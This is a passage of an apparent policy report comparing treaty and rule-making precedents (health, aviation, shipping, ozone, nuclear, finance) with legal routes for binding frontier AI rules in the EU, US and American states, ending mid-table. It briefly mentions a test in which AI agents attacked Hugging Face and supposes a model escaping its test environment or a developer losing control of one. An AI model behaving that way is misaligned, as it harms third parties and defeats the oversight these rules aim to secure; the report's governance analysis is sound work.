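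Changing a treaty usually requires states to consent again, which makes revision slow. In May 1998 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted to add two seats to its executive board. Two thirds of the members then had to accept the change individually, so it did not take effect until 15 September 2005, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendments to articles 24 and 25 of the Constitution*. A frontier AI test would be useless if it took seven years to update.

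Governments can avoid this delay by writing a treaty that authorises a body to adopt later rules. A state that ratifies the treaty agrees in advance to the rule-making procedure and usually keeps some way to opt out of individual rules. The Financial Stability Board, in the last row of the table, is the exception because it is not based on a treaty.

| Body | Source of its power | Vote needed | When a rule takes effect | How a state can avoid it |
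|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | WHO constitution, Articles 21 and 22 | Simple majority of members voting | For changes to the health regulations, normally 12 months after notice | Reject it or enter a reservation within 10 months |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Chicago Convention, Articles 37, 38 and 90 | Two thirds of the Council | Three months or more after notice, unless a majority of states disapprove | Notify a difference |
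| International Maritime Organization | Individual conventions, such as Article VIII of the ship safety convention | Two thirds of the parties voting | Normally 18 to 30 months after notice | Object in time |
| Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Article 2(9) | Consensus, otherwise two thirds, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | Six months after notice | Leave the Protocol |
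| International Atomic Energy Agency | A safeguards agreement with each state | Approval by the Agency's board and the state's consent | As the agreement provides | Refuse to sign, or leave the treaty that requires it |
| UN Security Council | UN Charter, Article 25 and Chapter VII | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Immediately, unless the resolution sets a date | None |
| Financial Stability Board | No treaty | Consensus | When each member enacts it | Decline to enact it |

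### Health: silence counts as acceptance

Article 21 of the WHO constitution lets the World Health Assembly, where every member has one vote, adopt binding regulations on five subjects. The five subjects, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), are measures against the international spread of disease, disease names, diagnostic standards, the safety of medicines in international trade, and the advertising and labelling of those medicines. Under Article 22, a regulation binds every member that does not reject it or enter a reservation in time, which lawyers call an opt-out procedure.

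The World Health Assembly has used its power to adopt binding regulations for only two sets of rules, the regulations on classifying diseases and the International Health Regulations. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international health emergency. The EU's Regulation 2022/2371 has no such deadline.

WHO's members adopted the latest amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, according to the European Union. The amendments created a new warning level, the pandemic emergency, and a mechanism to coordinate funding. WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024, and most had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments or enter reservations. Britain reviewed and accepted all of them, according to a government statement to the UK Parliament. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, less than 16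 months after adoption, for every state that had let its deadline pass.

The previous amendments, adopted in 2022, took much longer. Governments had 18 months to reject them and 24 months before they took effect, according to the WHO notice published by the Government of Canada. The amendments shortened these limits for future changes, but four states rejected them, so the old limits still applied to those four in 2024, as WHO explained in a letter released by Estonia's social affairs ministry, Sotsiaalministeerium (2024). An opt-out procedure can therefore leave members with different versions of the same rules, and even different deadlines for changing them.

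The United States rejected the 2024 amendments even though it had already given notice that it was leaving WHO. The State Department said the amendments would apply to the United States unless it formally rejected them, the Italian news agency 9colonne reported. They took effect four months before the US departure, which took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Constitution of the World Health Organisation*. Italy also rejected the amendments, in a letter dated 18 July 2025, and so did a few other states, according to the South Centre (2025), a research organisation set up by developing countries.

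WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding under the amended International Health Regulations, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The content of the amendments therefore offers little support for US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's claim that they "risk undermining our sovereign right to determine our own health policy". A better objection is that a government can accept a new international duty by doing nothing, so its parliament may never vote on it. Germany's constitution prevents this by requiring legislation before such amendments can bind the country, according to the ministry's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. Germany therefore rejected the amendments temporarily while it prepared the law.

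### The Pandemic Agreement still has no parties

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 under Article 19 of the WHO constitution, which covers treaties, so the Agreement binds only states that ratify it. Much of the Agreement, such as its provisions on funding and technology transfer, falls outside the five subjects that Article 21 covers.

No state can sign the Agreement yet, because it opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Signing will express political approval but will not bind a state to the provisions, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Outlines Long Road Ahead Before Pandemic Agreement Comes into Force*. The Agreement takes effect 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it, according to WHO.

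Wealthier countries want scientists to get pathogen data quickly and easily, while poorer ones want a guarantee that they will receive the resulting products, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). The ninth round of talks ended in November 2026 with what WHO called significant progress. Negotiators have scheduled three more rounds for January, February and March and hope to finish before the Assembly meets in May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). If they succeed, the Agreement will open for signature about two years after its adoption. Negotiations on AI incident alerts could face a similar dispute, because countries without frontier developers may want access to defensive AI models in return for their data.

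The Agreement, whose text is in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), has two procedures for changing its rules. If it had 60 parties, an ordinary amendment would take effect only after 40 accepted it, and would bind only those that accepted. For a technical or scientific annex, the parties may decide to use a six-month opt-out instead. If five parties objected in that time, the annex would bind the other 55. An AI treaty could use the same division, with ratification for the main duties and an opt-out for testing details.

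The Agreement also provides an unusual way to bind companies, through contracts they sign with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would have to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments, at least half of it as a donation. An AI body could make similar contracts with developers, but only if it had something they wanted.

### Aviation: comply or declare a difference

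The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets common rules for air travel. In Article 37 of the 1944 *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*, states commit to making their rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts standards for this purpose. Its Council long had 36 members, so 24 votes, or two-thirds, were enough to adopt a standard. Under Article 90, a majority of ICAO's 193 member states, or 97, can then block it.

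Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. If the Council amends a standard and a state does not change its rules to match, the state must say so within 60 days. ICAO then informs the other states. A state can thus lawfully depart from almost any standard, provided it discloses the departure. Over the high seas, where no state has sovereignty, Article 12 requires aircraft to follow ICAO's rules without exception.

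The Council can act fairly quickly. In March 2022 it adopted standards on electronic pilot licences, flight operations and aircraft maintenance, most of which were due to apply from 3 November, according to KCAA's *ICAO Council adopts new amendments supporting electronic pilot licenses* (2022). By contrast, governments signed two amendments to the Convention in October 2016, one of which enlarges the Council. These needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO reported their entry into force only after Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify.

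ICAO audits whether states have the laws, inspectors and oversight systems that its standards require. On average, states met 68.67% of what the auditors checked in 2022–2024, according to ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*. Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* reports a slight rise to 69% in 2025 and lists a shortage of qualified staff among the greatest weaknesses. The audits measure a government's capacity and do not show how many flights are unsafe.

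Accident investigation scored only 56.05%, one of the lowest results. Investigators finished only 63% of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 on time, and only 19% in Africa, according to IATA (the airlines' trade association) figures in UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*. AI incident reporting could fare even worse, since aviation has had decades to train investigators and a crash is much harder to hide than a failure inside a data centre.

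ICAO cannot fine a state, but its findings have commercial effects because other governments control access to their airspace. After ICAO publicly flagged a serious safety concern about Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights.

### Shipping: the burden moves to the objectors

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted its opt-out procedure after an older procedure failed. Under the 1960 version of its convention on the safety of life at sea, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none came into force. Many governments did not object to the changes but never completed the paperwork.

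The 1974 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) introduced tacit acceptance. Most technical amendments now count as accepted on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose combined merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. If there are fewer objections, the amendment takes effect six months later for everyone except the objectors. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure for a new security code for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and which took effect in July 2004.

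The country where a ship is registered must apply the rules to it, but some countries register many ships and inspect them poorly. The convention therefore lets officials in foreign ports check a ship's certificates and detain it if it is unsafe. Ships registered in countries outside the convention get no more favourable treatment, so a shipowner gains little by registering there.

### Ozone: a majority can bind everyone

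The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 2(9) lets the parties tighten the limits on chemicals the Protocol already covers. Such an "adjustment" binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no party can opt out while remaining in the Protocol. The parties have generally reached consensus, but governments have more reason to compromise when they know they can be outvoted.

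Governments accepted majority voting on how fast to cut chemicals the treaty already covers, but not on what else it might cover. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties needed one in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration that warm the climate, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

Compliance has been very good. Every UN member has ratified the Protocol, and the parties have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it bans. The voting rule was not the only reason. Substitutes were available, a fund helped developing countries pay for them, and the Protocol restricted trade with states that had not joined.

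Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a later analysis traced at least 40% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. A secret AI training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, but a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity.

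### Nuclear energy: advisory safety, binding inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes detailed safety standards for nuclear plants. The standards bind the Agency in its own operations and states in projects the Agency assists, but are otherwise advisory. A government can still make them law. The 2009 Euratom directive on nuclear safety drew on the Agency's principles and made some of them binding in Europe.

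The IAEA has much more power over the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement that gives the IAEA a legal right to check the state's records and inspect its nuclear sites. If inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council. States accepted these inspections because they feared secret weapons programmes more than accidents abroad, and because the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

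A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea expelled international inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspections gave other governments warning but could not make North Korea stop its weapons program.

Nuclear accidents also produced the fastest treaty among these examples. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. By 26 September governments had adopted a convention requiring a state to notify the IAEA and potentially affected countries of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. The convention needed only three states to take effect, which it did on 27 October. Governments that want AI incident alerts could copy both the duty to notify and the low threshold for taking effect, although a convention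 with three parties protects few people until others join.

### The Security Council can impose duties on every state

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council can use this power under Chapter VII once it has found a threat to international peace. It usually targets particular countries or groups, but in Resolution 1540 (2004) it imposed general duties on all states. The resolution requires them to adopt and enforce laws that stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and technology. These duties applied without ratification by national parliaments, and states could not opt out.

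Several governments objected that 15 states were legislating for the other 176 UN members. Defenders answered that terrorists could exploit any country with weak laws and that a treaty would have taken too long. Both of these arguments for the resolution also apply to frontier AI. The legal case for a similar AI resolution would be strongest if governments feared that a model could help a group build a biological weapon, because the Council has already treated that danger as a threat to peace. Resolution 1540 does not mention AI, but its definition of related materials includes technology on a state's own control list that could help someone make such weapons. A state that listed certain model weights could therefore bring them within its existing duty under the resolution.

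More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have filed at least one report on how they apply the resolution. But a report can describe a law that nobody enforces, and the committee that monitors the resolution has no power to punish governments.

The UN Security Council has also ordered a state to suspend research. In July 2006, it demanded in Resolution 1696 that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, including research and development. Iran continued to enrich uranium even after the Council imposed sanctions that December. Such an order is less likely for frontier AI because the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, can each veto it.

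### Finance: common standards without a treaty

The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate financial regulation. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, along with several international bodies. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, but members commit to implement agreed standards and let one another review their progress. Each jurisdiction uses its own laws to make the standards binding on its banks.

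In 2015 the Financial Stability Board agreed that the world's most important banks must have enough capital and long-term debt to absorb heavy losses without a public rescue. From 2022 the general minimum was 18% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The agreement was not legally binding, but the Federal Reserve made this kind of requirement binding on American banks in a rule adopted in 2016, and the EU did the same for its own banks in a 2019 regulation.

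Other reforms spread less evenly. In 2009 the G20 leaders promised that by the end of 2012 they would reform the trading of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. By 2019, 23 of 24 FSB jurisdictions required firms to report these trades, but only 13 had comprehensive rules on using trading platforms. Members adopted the reform that gave them information more readily than the one that changed how firms did business.

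Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board has a name similar to that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), but an AI version of the FSB would start from a weaker position. The FSB's members already supervised banks under national statutes when they agreed on the new standards. Most governments have no comparable authority over frontier AI developers, so they would have to pass laws before they could carry out a similar agreement.

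### What these powers could do for frontier AI

All the binding rules above, except WHO's planned contracts with manufacturers, create duties for states. A developer has to obey a rule only once a state has turned it into national law and given an authority the power to enforce it. That state can be where the developer is based or where it sells its models.

Incident alerts are the easiest task. A treaty could require governments to report serious incidents within 24 hours, as the International Health Regulations do. Governments could list the reportable incidents in an annex and update it through an opt-out procedure. But if the United States opted out, as it did from the 2024 amendments to the health regulations, other governments would lose their most important source of reports.

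Aviation and shipping offer the best precedents for release testing. The main treaty could require each state to forbid the release of any untested frontier model, and a technical committee could revise the tests. ICAO's eight months from vote to application would be tolerable for these revisions, but the 18 months or more that shipping needs would often be too long. States would have to decide how easily a government could opt out of a test. Under ICAO's rule, a government could announce that it would not test for cyberattacks, and other states could then refuse to accept its certificates. Under the Montreal rule, the government would have to apply the test or leave the treaty.

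States negotiating an AI treaty would also have to decide whose objections count most. If the treaty copied the shipping rule but measured computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could probably block a new test alone. Other governments would dislike this, but a test that the United States refused to apply would miss many of the most capable models anyway. Those governments could still keep untested American models off their own markets, much as ports detain unsafe foreign ships.

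A power to halt a particular model is much rarer. Governments explicitly denied WHO a similar power in Article 22(2) of the Pandemic Agreement, which bars WHO staff from ordering states to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. A treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol could let a majority of its parties lower a shared limit on the computing power used in training, which would stop any run above the new limit. This would work only if inspectors could find large training runs and the treaty already covered the kind of computing involved.

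Even a valid Security Council order to halt training would be addressed to a government, which would need power under its own law to stop the developer. If the government lacked that power, the developer could lawfully continue training in that country while the government was in breach of the UN Charter.

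## What legal footing could a worldwide frontier AI agreement have?

A worldwide agreement could build on a binding AI treaty that has not taken effect and a network of government testing institutes that has no legal powers. Governments did not design either one to control the most capable models. A stronger agreement would need consent from the United States, where most leading developers are based, and from the EU, which already regulates access to its market. American and EU law differ on who may give that consent.

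### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Its duties are broad, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Each party must:

- protect privacy, equality, transparency and accountability throughout an AI system's life cycle;
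- assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and repeat the assessment over time;
- offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and make sure people know when they are dealing with one;
- consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with these values;
- set up independent oversight and report on its progress within two years of joining.

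Negotiators avoided detailed rules because these could quickly become outdated and might deter potential signatories, according to *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a 2025 brief from the Berlin think tank GPPi.

The convention exempts activities that protect national security, and defence falls outside the Council of Europe's remit. The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face might still be covered if, for example, it put personal data at risk. But a government would have to interpret a human rights treaty broadly to regulate what was mainly a security failure.

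Each party can either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". GPPi calls this an opt-in, which is slightly too strong, because a party that declines must still address the risks. Norway chose to apply the obligations and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU declared that it will apply the obligations through the AI Act to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU, so its declaration adds little for models that are never released outside the laboratory.

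A Conference of the Parties will monitor the convention, make recommendations and consider amendments. It cannot penalise a government, and its members have not yet designed a procedure for checking compliance. An amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it, so the Conference could not use amendments to keep a frontier AI test up to date.

The convention is not in force in December 2026. It had 21 signatories by June, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but only the EU had ratified it as of 23 October. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. Even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

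The EU's way of joining makes the target harder to reach. Its ratification binds 27 countries but counts as one, and the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The three ratifications needed from Council members must therefore come from countries outside the EU, such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland, unless the EU lets its own members join as well.

### The network of testing institutes

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises on AI models.

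The network rests on a shared mission statement, not a treaty. It cannot demand access to a model, stop a release or require a member to adopt a test. Its members' powers differ. The EU's AI Office can demand access and the Commission can impose fines, while the British and American institutes generally depend on agreements with developers. If the network concluded that a model was too dangerous, only members with powers under their own laws could act.

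### Who may sign for Europe?

The answer starts with a dispute over ERTA, an agreement on lorry drivers' working hours that European governments were negotiating in the 1960s. During the negotiations, the European Economic Community adopted its own regulation on the subject. Its six member states nevertheless decided to finish the negotiations themselves, and the Commission sued the Council.

In *Commission v Council* (22/70, 1971), usually called the ERTA judgment, the Court held that once the Community has adopted common rules, its members may not, individually or together, take on obligations to outside countries that affect those rules. The Commission still lost, because most of the negotiations had taken place before the regulation existed and changing negotiators late could have endangered the agreement.

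The treaties now contain this principle. Article 216 TFEU lets the EU conclude an international agreement in four situations, including when the agreement is likely to affect common rules. Such agreements bind the EU institutions and the member states. Under Article 3(2), the EU's power is exclusive in so far as an agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". An agreement can meet this test without contradicting EU law if EU rules already cover the area to a large extent, as the Court held in 2014 about a treaty on broadcasters' rights (C-114/12).

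Suppose France and Canada wanted a treaty requiring 60 days of testing before any frontier model is released. France would probably need the EU to conclude the treaty or authorise it to do so. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) describes the AI Act's rules as "generally based on full harmonisation", which leaves little room for stricter national rules. An argument that a stricter test is compatible with the Act would therefore probably fail. The Court accepted a similar argument in 1993 about an international convention on chemicals at work, but because both the convention and the relevant EU rules set only minimum standards.

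#### How the EU joined the convention

Article 218 TFEU sets the procedure for making an agreement, which the EU followed for the Council of Europe convention:

1. The Council authorises negotiations and chooses the negotiator, which is usually the Commission.
2. The Council authorises signature. It did so on 28 August 2024 with 24 delegations in favour, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2024).
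3. Parliament gives its consent if the agreement covers a field where it normally legislates jointly with the Council. It approved the convention in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.
4. The Council concludes the agreement, generally by qualified majority. It did so on 21 April 2026, and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May.

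Before the last step, a member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court whether the agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds it incompatible, the agreement cannot take effect unless the parties amend it or the member states change the treaties.

The Council's decision rests on Article 114 together with Article 218(6)(a)(v), which requires Parliament's consent. The European Commission reasoned that the convention and the AI Act overlap so much that they should share a main legal basis. This reasoning is a little awkward, because the Court looks at an agreement's own aim and content, and the convention aims to protect human rights, not to improve a market. The Commission's best defence is probably that the EU will carry out the convention through the AI Act and other existing laws, so joining would not require it to legislate in a new field.

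The same overlap gave the EU exclusive competence, so only the EU became a party. It wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If all 21 signatories ratified and the other 20 had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes and could win any simple-majority vote alone. The other parties have an obvious reason to resist, and they can block the plan because the Conference must adopt its voting rules by consensus. If the EU fails to get 27 votes or another allocation that reflects its weight, the Commission should propose letting the member states join too.

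#### An agreement that goes beyond the AI Act

The convention does not settle who would sign a frontier AI treaty. Governments insisted in the 2026 decision that the EU must assess each future AI agreement separately. The Commission's case for exclusive competence also relied partly on the convention and the AI Act having similar exemptions for research, defence and national security. A treaty that let an international body halt internal research would regulate an area the Act exempts.

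Such a treaty would probably have to be a "mixed" agreement, in which both the EU and its member states take part. Mixed agreements are slow because every member state normally has to ratify them before they take full effect. The EU and Canada signed their trade agreement in 2016, and about ten member states had still not ratified it in 2025, although most of it applied provisionally.

Negotiators could avoid some of this delay by splitting the treaty. After the Court ruled in 2017 that the EU could not conclude a planned agreement with Singapore without its member states, the EU separated the trade rules from investment protection. The trade agreement took effect in 2019 without national ratifications. Negotiators could similarly put release testing in one AI agreement and research or military models in another. But the second agreement would cover some of the most dangerous work and might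 never get enough ratifications.

### Three American routes

The United States can accept a binding international agreement in three ways.

| Route | Who must agree | Example | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | Montreal Protocol | May need a separate statute |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and majorities in both houses | 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada | The approving statute can impose duties |
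| Executive agreement | The president, within his existing powers | 1981 agreement with Iran to free American hostages | New duties generally need a statute |

All three can bind the United States under international law, but an American court will not necessarily enforce the agreement against a company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable in American courts without legislation, even though the United States had a treaty duty to comply with it. The Court also held that the president could not make the judgment enforceable by issuing a memorandum.

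If an AI body adopted new rules after the treaty took effect, American courts might not enforce them. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the pesticide methyl bromide were not enforceable law in American courts, partly because letting an international body make domestic law would raise serious constitutional questions. For the same reason, an AI body's order to pause a training run would probably have no direct effect on an American developer. Congress could address this by authorising a federal agency to halt the run once the international body had found a danger.

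The politics are at least as difficult. A treaty needs 67 Senate votes if all 100 senators are present. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and the EU has since renewed its push for a global pact, according to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report. But Congress cannot commit the United States to an international agreement without the president, and overriding his veto of an AI law takes two thirds of both houses. The new majority could still hold hearings, fund testing or attach conditions to other laws.

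An executive agreement avoids a vote in Congress but is easier to abandon. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and President Trump has since withdrawn from it twice. That risk may be acceptable for incident alerts, because governments can share much of the information under powers they already have. Release tests and halt orders need a statute that outlasts one administration.

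### What the current proposals could bind

The best-known current proposals range from a treaty that could be used to stop AI development to calls for new institutions whose legal form is unsettled.

| Proposal | Could it bind? | Whom? | By what mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Yes | States that ratify, and developers through national law | Audits above a computing threshold, with a power to pause development |
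| Leaders' statement, September 2026 | Not by itself | States that later join an institution with binding powers | A new treaty on standards and verification |
| Canada's Technology Stability Board | Not on its proposed model | Nobody directly | Members put agreed tests into national law |
| EU ministers' calls, 1 December 2026 | Not by themselves | Developers under a new EU law, or states under a treaty | EU legislation, or an agreement under Article 218 |

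#### A treaty that could pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would apply when a model's training exceeds a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The existing network lacks this power, and each state that ratified the treaty would have to write it into national law.

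The training compute threshold determines how many developers the treaty would cover. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10^21 operations to 10^25, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. OpenAI used about 300 times the lowest figure to train GPT-3 in 2020. A treaty with a threshold as low as 10^21 would cover a lot of ordinary research, and governments would find it harder to justify a power to pause so many projects.

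Researchers also expect the threshold to need frequent revision, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation. Under one proposal, governments would meet at least once a year to review it, and under another, reviews would happen every couple of months. An annex with an opt-out procedure would allow revisions this frequent.

A legal test for "unacceptable" risk is harder to write. Some researchers want regulators to prove that a model is dangerous before they intervene, while others want developers to prove that it is safe. The choice could decide most cases, because the British institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If developers had to provide that proof today, the power to pause could work almost like a ban. If regulators had to prove danger, they might get convincing evidence only after an incident.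 A treaty could define specific triggers, such as a model escaping its test environment, but it would then miss dangers that its drafters did not foresee.

The EU could probably give an international body some decision-making power. In Opinion 1/76, the Court accepted this in principle for a fund that would compensate owners of inland barges, although it rejected the fund's design. It noted that the fund had only narrowly defined executive powers. A general discretion to stop AI research is much broader, so the EU would face less legal risk if the institutes made findings and the Commission took the final decision.

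Governments would also have to decide which states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. A treaty that could take effect without the United States and China might not cover most leading developers, but requiring both to ratify would let either block it indefinitely. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force.

#### The leaders' statement

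*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey were among the countries behind the non-binding call of September 2026. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to *Dan Neculăescu* (caleaeuropeana.ro, 2026).

Besides setting standards, the proposed institution could enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The General Assembly could create a body by resolution to study risks and hold meetings, but it could not give inspectors a right to enter a data centre that way, because that requires a treaty or the consent of the government concerned. A meeting could lead to a decision to halt a model, but the statement does not propose letting the institution order a halt.

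Germany, Finland and Ireland could sign the statement individually because it creates no legal obligations, but they would need the EU's involvement to negotiate a treaty that affected the AI Act. The new institution would therefore have to admit the EU as a member, which many UN agencies do not do, unless the EU authorised its member states to join on its behalf. Those states would then have to coordinate their positions.

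#### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Prime Minister Mark Carney has suggested an AI board similar to the Financial Stability Board. AI minister Evan Solomon said it would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He discussed it with G7 counterparts in September. Global News (2026) reports that on 3 December he said Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly" but did not directly answer whether the board would go ahead.

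The comparison with finance fits poorly in one respect, because the Financial Stability Board does not examine banks' products before they go on sale. Solomon's board would test individual models, so it would need access to them, secure computers and a large technical staff. Developers could grant access voluntarily, but only national laws could require it or block the release of a model that failed.

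The Technology Stability Board could still affect binding law in Europe. If the EU wrote the Board's tests into the AI Act, the tests would bind developers that sell in Europe, and the Council could decide how EU governments should vote on them. The Court ruled on a similar case in 2014 (C-399/12), involving an international wine organisation to which many member states belonged but the EU did not. The organisation's recommendations were not binding, but EU wine law incorporated them, so the Court held that the Council could decide in advance what position the member states would take on them.

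#### The ministers' calls in Brussels

On 1 December, as EU telecoms ministers met in Brussels, Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, called on the EU to initiate an international agreement on safe AI. He also argued that developers' voluntary commitments were not enough (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). Hungary has proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would take part during development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model.

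His remarks have no legal effect, but the Council could ask the Commission to propose a law or to recommend opening treaty negotiations. The team's expert work would be fairly easy to arrange, because the AI Act already lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate models. The power to stop development would need a new EU law, and Article 114 could support such a law only for models connected with the market.

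Greece's minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, made a smaller proposal at the same meeting. He wants the AI Office to check developers' safeguards independently, using Europe's publicly supported AI computing centres, according to the Greek news site Newsit. This would mostly require money and access to computers, since the Office already has legal powers to evaluate models. The checks would improve the evidence for any later order but would not give the Office any new power to issue one.

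Incident alerts are also on the EU's agenda. In October Hungary suggested a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, and Finland and Estonia have called for EU-level measures to respond to serious incidents, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Such a network could be set up without a new law, but a duty to use it would require one.

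### Is a non-binding board a good place to start?

President Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN in September and has also claimed that the calls for regulation are the product of a conspiracy. A more serious argument for his position is that an international board could stop an American company from developing a valuable technology, but American voters could not remove the board's members. The United States might also worry that it would obey the board's decisions while a rival government quietly ignored them.

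On accountability, no new treaty would bind the United States without its consent, and Congress could require an American agency to make every decision that affects an American company. The worry about cheating is harder to answer, because tracking chips and data centres may not reveal exactly what a developer is training. American participation would make verification easier but would not solve the problem.

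A non-binding board would avoid much of this dispute. It could begin without ratification, whereas the Council of Europe convention was still four ratifications short of taking effect more than two years after its adoption. American officials could take part without a Senate vote. The board could also improve the tests before any government made them compulsory, which matters because evaluation results can change substantially with the wording of a prompt.

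The main objection is that voluntary cooperation is weakest when a safety measure is expensive. A developer may stop allowing tests when a result threatens a profitable launch, and a government may withhold an alert that would embarrass it. Tanács makes this point about companies' promises, and it applies to governments too. A board might also make binding rules less likely if leaders could cite it as proof that they had acted.

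The case for starting with a board is still convincing for alerts and test methods, where governments can learn a lot without new powers. It is much weaker for halt orders, because a board that can only recommend a halt needs the developer or its home government to agree. Governments could reduce the risk of delay by committing at the outset to put the board's tests into national law by a fixed date and by starting treaty negotiations at the same time. The EU could do either without waiting for the United States.

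## Can American states adopt common frontier AI rules?

Most leading frontier developers are American, so a rule that binds them at home can do more than a treaty their government never joins. State governments can adopt such a rule without the president's agreement. An American state can regulate almost anything unless the US Constitution or a federal law prevents it, whereas the EU needs a specific grant of power before it legislates. California, New York and Illinois have used this power to pass frontier AI laws.

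### Three laws that mostly match

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025, amended 2026 | 2026 |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties apply | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
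| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |

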